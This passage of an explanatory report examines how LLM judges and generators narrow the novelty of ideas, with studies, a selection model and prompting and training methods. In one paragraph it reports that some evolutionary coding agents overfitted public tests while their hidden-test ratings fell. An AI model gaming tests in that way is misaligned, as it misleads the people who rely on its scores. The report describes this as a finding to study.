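Embedding distance takes little compute, but the result depends on the encoder, the model that turns texts into embeddings. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the average distance between essays was almost the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824). With an encoder for style, it was much larger for people (0.348) than for models (0.089).

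Wording can also affect an embedding meant to capture meaning. To check for this, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 of their product ideas and then recalculated the similarities. Differences that remain after the rephrasing probably come from the ideas themselves. When Deng and colleagues compared people's ideas with a model's, the gap in diversity was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large by one embedding measure as by counts of categories.

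A count of distinct answers is easier to interpret. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the classifier behind *NoveltyBench* (2025) was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that people had labelled equivalent or different. The score is the number of groups of equivalent answers, so it ignores how evenly the answers are spread. Forty-nine proposals for a gaming evening and one for a homework club score two, the same as 25 of each. The classifier's groups may also not reflect the differences that matter to a librarian.

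People can recognise that an "AI-powered peer-learning hub" is a homework club, but sorting answers by hand is slow. People may also disagree about whether film nights and gaming evenings belong in the same group, so at least two people should sort the same answers independently. A practical compromise is to have people assess a sample, then use the automatic measure that agrees with them best. When Chen and colleagues did this for research proposals, the Vendi Score agreed best of the measures they tested.

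These methods all measure diversity. Automatic measures of novelty are less reliable. Lu and colleagues tested several such measures on texts they had labelled creative or uncreative. They compared plots by people with plots by models, unconventional solutions to practical problems with conventional ones, and accepted conference papers with rejected ones of similar soundness and presentation. The Creativity Index in the table measures how much of a text consists of phrases absent from a large collection of web text. Concept distance is the average embedding distance between a text's five main concepts. Each cell gives the average for the creative texts first, then the average for the uncreative ones.

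| Measure | Plots | Practical solutions | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03, 7.36 | 13.98, 14.11 | 8.62, 8.50 |
| Concept distance | 0.447, 0.421 | 0.402, 0.402 | 0.420, 0.435 |
| LLM judge | 2.69, 2.02 | 3.02, 2.60 | 2.84, 2.85 |

No measure worked in all three fields. Perplexity was slightly higher for the uncreative texts in two of them, which fits the earlier warning that it measures wording. The LLM judge did best on average scores, but when the researchers required high marks for both logic and originality, only 3 of the 150 human plots passed. The labels are rough, since a rejected paper may be more novel than an accepted one, and annotators agreed with them on only 73% of the pairs they checked. Even a perfect measure would therefore seem to make some mistakes. Still, none of these scores is reliable enough for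 an audit without expert ratings of novelty.

### What can serve as truth

Expert ratings can also be inconsistent. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six machine-written ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers weren't told it would be repeated. Their two ratings of it had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. The weight that researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably.

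Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM judge to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the machine-written ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the gain disappeared after subtracting the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea. The corrected estimate was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain is still possible. Audits that compare ratings from different dates should therefore include repeated items.

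Unreliable ratings also make it harder to match pairs on merit. Suppose conventional proposals average 6 in merit, unconventional ones average 5, and ratings have a reliability of 0.59. A conventional proposal rated 7 then has an expected merit of 6 + 0.59 × 1, or about 6.6. An unconventional one with the same rating has an expected merit of 5 + 0.59 × 2, or about 6.2, because more of its high rating is likely to be luck. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces this gap.

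A more direct test is to carry the proposals out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic they had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the projects. The table compares their scores out of 10 with those that other experts had given the written ideas.

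| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine ideas fell significantly further on all four scores. They had started ahead and finished slightly behind, although the final differences weren't significant when each idea counted once. Si and colleagues attribute much of the fall to weaknesses that reviewers noticed only after seeing results, such as missing comparisons and high costs. Some machine ideas originally included studies with human participants that proved impractical, but leaving those ideas out didn't change the conclusion.

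All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the model that wrote the machine ideas is now old, so the fall may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the result is a good reason not to pair a human proposal with a machine-written one in an audit. If experts overrate machine ideas that haven't been executed, two proposals with the same rating may differ considerably in merit.

Executing an idea is also an imperfect test of it, because the result depends partly on who carries it out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models turn ideas into code and run the experiments. On one task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when Claude implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them.

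Ideas are easier to check against later publications, but this method suits the audit badly. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a model write 200 research ideas as if it were June 2023, then searched for similar papers from the next 30 months. An idea scored high if it resembled a well-cited paper or one at a leading conference, and zero if it resembled none. Among the 100 ideas written with access to earlier papers, this score correlated at −0.29 with an LLM judge's novelty ratings. Jiang infers that judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But the correlation could also be negative if the judge rated novelty correctly, since a good idea that nobody else pursued scores zero. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" in the score.

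For the library, the best available truth is probably a few inexpensive trials, including some of plans that the judge rejected.

### Testing the judge again on generated proposals

A judge that agrees with experts on human-written proposals may not agree with them on generated ones. In human proposals, a clear structure and a well-argued gap in the literature may be signs of careful thought. A model can supply both for any idea, so in generated proposals they don't distinguish good from bad. Sternlicht and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 looked stable on human ideas but not on machine-written ones, and Sinhahajari and colleagues found that judges favoured generated research questions that experts ranked lower.

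A judge model's validation against human ratings can go out of date, even when the validation texts included some machine writing. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* used a panel of judge models whose scores correlated at 0.644 with people's ratings of 97 older stories, some written by people and some by models from 2023. The panel then scored 60 pairs of stories by newer models, with one story in each pair from a model trained to reason at length. The panel preferred that story in 59 pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes.

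These two figures aren't directly comparable, because a judge that consistently detected a small advantage could also choose the same side nearly every time. The readers barely agreed with one another either. But on the 20 pairs from DeepSeek's models, the panel chose the reasoning model's story 95% of the time, while readers chose it only 43% of the time. The older stories varied widely in quality, so a judge could match people's ratings by telling good stories from bad ones, even if it couldn't decide close cases.

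Agreement between judges doesn't solve this problem. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) tested a pipeline that prompts a model to look for hidden assumptions, missing topics and counterarguments in a set of documents. Judges from three model families rated its analyses 8% to 32% higher than those from a single prompt, depending on the judge and the field. Of four experts who didn't know which analysis was which, two preferred the single prompt, one preferred the pipeline, and one saw no meaningful difference.

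The two experts who preferred the single prompt thought many of the assumptions the pipeline had found were obvious to anyone in the field. According to the study, judges reward making things explicit, while practitioners want to learn something new. Without the rubric, the judges still chose the pipeline's analysis in 96.2% of comparisons. Four experts are too few to show that the judges were wrong, and a newcomer might benefit from having the obvious spelled out. But a developer who had consulted only the three judges would have expected the experts to agree with them.

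### Following proposals through the pipeline

The last part of the audit is to run the whole system many times and save every draft. Experts then rate the novelty and merit of a random sample of drafts from each stage, including rejected ones, without knowing which the system kept. Rating only the drafts it kept would not show whether it had rejected good ones.

The auditor can then compare survival rates for ordinary and unusual drafts of equal merit. Suppose the first filter keeps 60% of the ordinary drafts and 48% of the unusual ones, and the final ranking selects 10% of the remaining ordinary drafts and 6% of the remaining unusual ones. Overall, 6% of the ordinary drafts and 2.9% of the unusual ones win, so an unusual draft has about half the chance of an equally good ordinary one.

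Measuring the average novelty and merit of proposals at each stage helps show whether a filter is worth keeping. If novelty falls while merit rises, the filter may be removing bad ideas that happen to be unusual. If novelty falls and merit stays the same, the filter is discarding unusual proposals without improving the average proposal.

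## Does this bias limit what AI systems can discover?

A judge can remove most of a pipeline's novelty while barely lowering the merit of the winner. To see how, suppose a generator drafts 100 proposals. Merit and novelty are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An unbiased judge scores proposals on merit alone, while a biased judge also takes off half a point for each point of novelty:

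score = merit − 0.5 × novelty

The highest of 100 draws from such a curve averages about 2.51, so the unbiased judge's winner has an expected merit of 2.51 and an expected novelty of 0. The biased judge's scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, so the highest of them averages about 2.80. On average, four fifths of that score, or about 2.24, comes from merit. The other 0.56 comes from being conventional, which corresponds to a novelty of −1.12. A winner with these average values has only slightly less merit than the unbiased judge's choice, but it is more conventional than about 87% of the drafts.

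For any penalty λ, the winner's expected merit is 2.51/√(1 + λ²) and its expected novelty is −2.51λ/√(1 + λ²). When λ is small, merit falls roughly in proportion to λ² and novelty in proportion to λ, so novelty falls much faster. The last column of the table gives the chance that the winner is more than one standard deviation above average in novelty.

| Penalty λ | Expected merit | Expected novelty | Chance of a very novel winner |
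|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | −0.25 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2.40 | −0.72 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | −1.12 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.77 | −1.77 | under 0.1% |

The penalty of 0.5 is only an illustration. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, the gap of about one standard deviation between the least and most novel grant proposals corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.3, if we ignore random error in the scores. Some LLM judges overrate the novelty of ordinary ideas. A judge that rewarded real novelty would have a negative λ.

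Drafting more proposals makes the winning proposal better but also more conventional. With 1,000 drafts and a novelty penalty of 0.5, its expected merit rises to 2.90 and its expected novelty falls to −1.45.

### Rare breakthroughs and repeated rounds

The bias reduces the winner's merit more if the best ideas tend to be unusual. If merit and novelty have a correlation of 0.5, the unbiased judge's winner is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above average in merit and 1.25 above average in novelty. The biased judge's winner is expected to be 2.17 standard deviations above average in merit, with average novelty.

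The bias can hurt a single exceptional idea even more. Suppose one of the 100 drafts has a merit of 4 and a novelty of 3. An unbiased judge would almost always choose it. The biased judge scores it 2.5, while the best of the other 99 scores 2.80 on average, so the biased judge chooses the exceptional draft only about 28% of the time.

Losses also build up when winners seed the next round, as they do in Google's Co-Scientist. If each new batch is centred on the last winner and spread as widely as the first, expected novelty falls by 1.12 every round and reaches −5.6 after five. A draft that would have been ordinary in the first batch would then be almost impossible, so the bias would in practice cap novelty. If new drafts keep only half of the previous winner's distance from the original average, expected novelty levels off at about −2.24.

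### Discoveries that surprised mathematicians

A low limit on what any AI system can discover would be hard to reconcile with the mathematics AI systems produced in 2026. One result concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946, Paul Erdős found a grid with carefully chosen spacing that does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that.

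In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Under Erdős's conjecture, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 would have to shrink to zero as n grew. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Human experts were biased toward the accepted answer in this case. Most had agreed with Erdős and put more effort into proving the conjecture than disproving it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who commented on the proof for OpenAI, thinks this belief held people back. She says the experts who examined the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for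 one.

The model used known tools from algebraic number theory, although nobody had successfully applied them to this problem before. Scientific American concluded that fundamentally new ideas were still beyond language models. The new application was still useful elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that four mathematicians later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

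In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a function built from polynomials is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. The counterexample is reversible near every point but sends three different points to the same place, so the result does not determine the starting point. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that checking it takes only a brief calculation, but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with the proof checker Isabelle.

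The strongest evidence of a new idea came in October, when OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation would do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages giving the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. She describes the proof's central code, a way of encoding information, as "completely new" and "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists.

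A judge that valued clear writing or familiar methods might have rejected this paper. But the paper came with a version of its proof for Lean, a program that checks every step, so its acceptance didn't depend on anyone's taste. In the selection model, a perfect external check corresponds to λ = 0 and no random error.

A reliable check also makes a low success rate acceptable. According to Quanta Magazine, one Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The researchers could use a check to discard the failures, without guessing which of the 353 attempts looked promising.

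These successes don't rule out bias in the generators, because nobody knows how many good ideas the models never tried. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, noticed that it made little progress when they told it the answer was unknown, so they learned to prompt it as if the problem were easier. Their observation is informal, but it suggests that describing a problem as unsolved can limit what a model attempts, before there is any result to check.

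A proof checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. Barreto once announced a solution to an Erdős problem and learned hours later that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

### Search by running code

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses automatic checks throughout its search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model modifies some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only top-ranked correct programs enter the database used for later rounds. The system also uses methods that preserve variety, such as keeping several separate populations of programs.

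According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve evaluates code by running it instead of relying on the subjective judgment of people or language models. AlphaEvolve uses the best-scoring programs to generate new ones in later rounds, so a judge's bias would otherwise build up.

However, an external check doesn't by itself make a search original. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The systems most often adjusted the numbers in an existing program. They changed a program's structure less often, although such changes were among the most likely to improve the score. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

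The check can also measure the wrong thing. On the programming problems, two of the four systems overfitted the public tests at least 30% of the time. In one case, a system's public score rose while its rating on hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. A search that relies on such a score will keep building on the wrong programs, whether or not a language model helps select them.

People still decide what the evaluator rewards, and if they consider only familiar goals, an unbiased evaluator won't correct that. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

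### Decisions without a check

The library has no program that can run the Friday-night plan and return a score. The director could try the plan for a term, but the trial would take months and its results might not apply to another town. Strategy and policy are even harder to test, because a company or a country can't repeat the same decade with a different plan.

Choosing a research direction also takes judgment, even in mathematics. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Several experts told Scientific American that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than the counterexample, because such proofs usually require new insights that apply elsewhere.

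The mathematical discoveries therefore show that a generator can produce something experts didn't expect, but not that an LLM judge would have recognised it. If LLM judges had ranked research plans for the unit distance problem before May 2026, they might well have put a plan to disprove the conjecture below a plan to prove it, since most experts were trying to prove it.

### Scientists rate hypotheses for their own papers

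Evidence from fields without quick checks is less encouraging. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, extracted the puzzle behind each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then asked 26 models for hypotheses, without showing them the authors' own. Each author received five of the models' hypotheses, and 6,749 authors returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the idea.

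Authors preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. In a regression that predicted willingness to adopt a hypothesis, its rated probability of being true had a weight of 0.31, feasibility 0.13 and novelty 0.12. The weight on novelty is positive, although Bao and colleagues describe the result as discounting novelty. Between two hypotheses that seemed equally probable and feasible and were equally close to their own work, authors tended to favour the more novel one. Much of their preference for familiar ideas may therefore come from doubt that unfamiliar ones are true. These authors had already committed to one answer in a paper, so they may have been more attached to familiar ideas than other experts would be.

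Every model proposed null hypotheses, such as "this treatment has no effect", less often than the human authors did. Bao and colleagues suggest this may be because scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the training data. Models that reason before answering covered a wider range of ideas than those that don't, but they also proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors.

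Three LLM judges then rated hypotheses with the same instructions as the authors. Their scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any quality. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 9.

When the researchers turned the ratings into pairs, one judge, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, identified the more novel hypothesis in only 43% of them. A judge that gives two hypotheses the same score cannot match the author's choice, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that it preferred conventional ideas. A small model trained on the authors' ratings did better, choosing correctly in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. All three judges are old by current standards, so newer ones may perform better.

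When scores this unreliable are added to the selection model, random error becomes a bigger problem than bias. If an unbiased judge's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with merit, the best-scored of 100 drafts has an expected merit of about 0.88 instead of 2.51. Random error thus lowers expected merit by about 1.63 points, six times as much as the penalty of 0.5 did in the original example. Adding that penalty to the unreliable judge lowers expected novelty to only about −0.43, because selection now depends mostly on random error. An individual author's ratings are also unreliable, so the judges' correlation with real merit could be higher than 0.35.

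### People who write with AI

Generators can also narrow what people produce, even without an LLM judge. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

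In Doshi and Hauser's study, readers rated stories as 5.4% more novel when the writer had access to one AI idea and 8.1% more novel when the writer had access to five. The benefit went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. But the stories within each AI group were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone were. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points.

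Later research broadly agrees. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that people's work became slightly more alike when they used AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unassisted work about 59% of the time.

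The effect was stronger in tasks with a constrained subject than in open-ended tasks. Proposals for a library or a company have many constraints, so they may be closer to the constrained tasks. The meta-analysis also suggests that the effect may persist after people stop using AI.

When people use AI also matters. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams a product-design task with separate stages for finding and selecting ideas. Teams with AI access during the first stage collected about 20 ideas, compared with about 4 for teams without it, and then cut them to fewer than three proposals. Experts rated the creativity of their work 0.62 standard deviations higher than that of teams with the same amount of access during the selection stage. Ratings from ten LLM judges reflected the benefit of AI access but not the disadvantage of receiving it late,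 so a company that relied on them might have concluded that the timing didn't matter.

### The judge's share of the loss

Neither these studies nor the earlier ones on ranking and debate isolate the novelty lost to an LLM judge alone. Doshi and Hauser measured how a generator affects writers, with no judge selecting the stories. Bao and colleagues compared judges' scores with authors' ratings but didn't use the judges to filter hypotheses and then measure what was left. Nguyen and colleagues had a judge choose among independent drafts, but they measured only the diversity of the chosen drafts, not their novelty.

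In the selection model, the loss of novelty is 1.12 standard deviations, but no one has measured the actual loss yet. To isolate it, researchers would need to give the same pool of proposals to an LLM judge and to a selector that uses only experts' merit ratings, then compare the novelty of their choices.

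## What widens the range of ideas a model produces?

The easiest way to get more varied drafts from a language model is to change a sampling setting. Writing better prompts takes more thought, and retraining the model takes the most work. Any of these can add variety without adding good ideas, so it matters how researchers measured quality and whether they used another language model to judge it.

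### Temperature

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. At temperature T, software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 1. In the earlier example of typicality bias, training cut the Friday-night keys plan from the base model's one answer in ten to one in 244. If each plan were a single token, a temperature of 2 would raise that to about one in 21, and a temperature of 3 would restore it to one in ten.

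Real proposals contain hundreds of tokens, though, and temperature affects all of them, including those where only one continuation makes sense. If the right next token has a probability of 0.999 at a temperature of 1, and a thousand wrong ones have a probability of one in a million each, the chance of a wrong token rises from 0.1% to about 9% at a temperature of 1.5 and 50% at 2. The choice of idea may depend on only a few tokens, while an error can occur at any token, so the text can become incoherent before the ideas become much more varied.

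Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 990 ideas for fitness products and sorted them by purpose, appeal and form. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of different combinations only from 89 to 97, while people produced 209 with the same number of ideas. At a temperature of 2, the output was often too garbled to sort. Yun and colleagues also found that models kept giving similar answers at high temperatures.

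In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2-Chat write stories at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six raters judged each story's novelty by comparing it with the one the model wrote when it always chose the most likely token. The researchers found that temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence.

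However, those labels reflect how much of the variation in ratings the whole statistical model explained, including differences between raters. Temperature itself had small effects. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased novelty by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and reduced how easy the stories were to follow by about 0.5. The software also limited the language model to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which probably prevented some nonsense.

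Many recent commercial models no longer let developers change the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer asks for anything but the default, according to Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 doesn't support the setting either, according to *Day 0 Support*, a guide from LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to many models. Gemini 3.7 Flash ignores it, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, and Deng and colleagues found no such setting on GPT-5.6 Sol. Temperature is now mainly an option for older models and for open ones that people run themselves.

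### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias explanation, also propose a prompt called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for five answers and a probability for each. In a stricter version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

They reason that a narrow model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, and that the typical reply to a request for several answers is a varied set. The library's model would nearly always give the gaming evening if asked for one plan, but a typical reply to a request for five plans with probabilities has to include some others.

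Verbalized sampling raised the diversity of creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting, measured by embedding distance. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", direct prompting kept producing stories about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, the subjects included a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

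People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, but for poems and stories the probabilities seem to have mattered more. The paper's headline gain of 25.7% in human evaluation scores comes from ratings of diversity, not quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged quality, gave the standard version somewhat lower marks than direct prompting. The drop was smaller for larger models, and some of the more elaborate versions raised larger models' marks.

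Two other tests didn't depend on an LLM judge's preferences. On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers, and almost all its answers were still correct. Zhang and colleagues also had models write 1,000 maths problems with each prompt and trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on standard maths tests was 36.1% for models trained on problems from verbalized sampling, 34.3% for those from plain lists and 30.6% for those written one at a time. The extra variety was useful, though plain lists accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over writing problems one at a time.

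A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), casts more doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. It asked models for as many answers as possible to simple questions and measured what share of the possible answers they covered. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, adding probabilities to the request lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%. When the instruction was in the system prompt, as in the original method, adding them raised coverage only from 76.3% to 77.6%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with probabilities wherever the instruction was placed. A director could therefore start by asking for a long list, and add probabilities only if they help.

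### Personas and revision

Asking a model for a list of ideas widens the range within one session, but two directors who use the same prompt may still get the same list. Deng and colleagues separate these problems in their cognitive framework for idea diversity. Within a session, early ideas constrain later ones, which psychologists call fixation. Separate sessions with a model also start from the same knowledge, whereas different people start from different knowledge, which they call knowledge partitioning.

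The researchers gave each session a persona to restore different starting points. In some sessions the model answered as a well-known fitness entrepreneur, and in others as an ordinary person drawn at random from a public dataset, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The researchers also tried to reduce fixation with a revision prompt, in which the model wrote ten short titles, made them bolder and more distinct, and only then expanded them.

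Each condition had 99 sessions of ten ideas. A model assigned each idea one of 9 health purposes, one of 9 psychological appeals and one of 10 product forms. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The third column shows how many categories the first ideas of ten random sessions covered, which measures how varied the starting points were. The last column shows the average rate at which new categories appeared during a session, and a low rate suggests fixation.

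| Ideas from | Different combinations | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.020 |
| Model, no special prompt | 68 | 4.22 | 0.992 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 172 | 12.99 | 0.815 |
| Ordinary personas | 198 | 13.05 | 0.816 |
| Revision | 144 | 8.25 | 1.410 |
| Ordinary personas and revision | 263 | 15.10 | 1.215 |

Giving the model personas made its first ideas nearly as varied as people's, but narrowed the range of ideas within each session. Revision widened that range, and with both personas and revision, the model covered more combinations than people did. A similar revision task didn't make people's ideas more varied.

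Without special prompts, the model added new categories about as fast as people did, so its lack of variety came almost entirely from its starting points. This problem may be getting worse, since first ideas from the older GPT-4o covered 8.71 categories, about twice as many as those from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence for fixation is weaker. Deng and colleagues compare the rates with a maximum of 3, since each idea has three categories. But some repetition is inevitable, so even ten ideas drawn at random, with every category equally likely, would give a rate of only about 1.75. The rate would be lower still if some categories were more popular, even if early ideas had no influence on later ones. The researchers also requested all ten ideas at once in the revision sessions, but one at a time in the others. When they added revision to one-at-a-time sessions, personas with revision still did best,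 but by a smaller margin.

Models did the sorting, although the conditions came out in the same order with a second model's labels. More importantly, nobody rated whether the products would be useful, so the 263 combinations are evidence only of more varied ideas.

### Avoiding the obvious answer

Collier found that telling models to avoid the obvious answer moved them to the same second answer. The library example shows how this can happen. After training, the model gives the gaming evening a probability of 0.885, the homework club 0.111 and the keys plan 0.004. If the instruction only rules out the gaming evening, the other two keep their proportions, so the homework club gets 96% of the answers and the keys plan 4%. In the base model, the split would have been 75% to 25%. Training therefore also concentrated the remaining answers on the second choice. If other companies' models rank the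 plans in the same order, they will all move to the homework club.

The revision prompt is a partial test because it asks each session for bolder ideas without showing it what the others wrote. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first ideas in revised sessions covered fewer categories than those in ordinary sessions (7.11 versus 9.14), and the sessions may have been converging on the same notion of a bold idea. But the same prompt widened the range of first ideas with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the effect depends on the model.

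Giving the model something different in each session helps more reliably. Creative Priming, for example, trains a model to write varied advice for the generator. Specific facts about the asker can also add variety and may make the answers more suitable. Deng and colleagues suggest that a fitness company write personas for the customers it wants to reach, such as a rural user without a gym or a mother returning to exercise after giving birth. A librarian could instead start one session with the fact that the last bus leaves at six, and another with the fact that there is an unused workshop in the basement.

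A random choice adds variety without extra information. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one method, String Seed of Thought, which puts random strings into the process. Software can also pick from a list the model has written. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations in which one person asks another to give to charity. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies, and software chose one at random, in some runs according to the probabilities the model had stated. The simulated donations matched real people's more closely than with direct prompting. For proposals, the quality of a random pick depends on the list, and a weak plan is as likely to be chosen as a strong one unless someone removes the weak ones first.

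### Rewarding diversity in training

Prompts work around a narrow model, whereas training can change how likely it is to draft an unusual plan in the first place. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, propose a method called DARLING. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it:

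Div(yᵢ) = (number of other answers that differ from yᵢ) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of answers. The reward for answer yᵢ to prompt x is its quality score times its diversity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

r_darling(x, yᵢ) = r(x, yᵢ) × Norm(Div(yᵢ))

Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the library's model writes three versions of the gaming evening, each with a quality of 0.8, and one keys plan with a quality of 0.7.

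| Draft | Quality | Quality minus average | Diversity | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming evening (each of three) | 0.8 | +0.025 | 1/3 | 0.267 | −0.108 |
| Friday-night keys | 0.7 | −0.075 | 1 | 0.700 | +0.325 |

DARLING makes the keys plan more common, whereas training on quality alone would make it rarer. But a poor plan with a quality of 0.3 would also have scored higher than the three gaming evenings. Multiplying quality by diversity prevents worthless answers from being rewarded, but still rewards mediocre ones, at least until they become common enough to lose their diversity bonus.

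An earlier method, DivPO, instead uses preference pairs to train the model to prefer the most distinctive of the good answers to the least distinctive answer. Li and colleagues compared these methods on two Llama assistants trained further with 10,000 real chat prompts. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers in a standard test, adjusted for length, and variety by the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

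| Further training | 8B quality | 8B variety | 70B quality | 70B variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | not tested | not tested |
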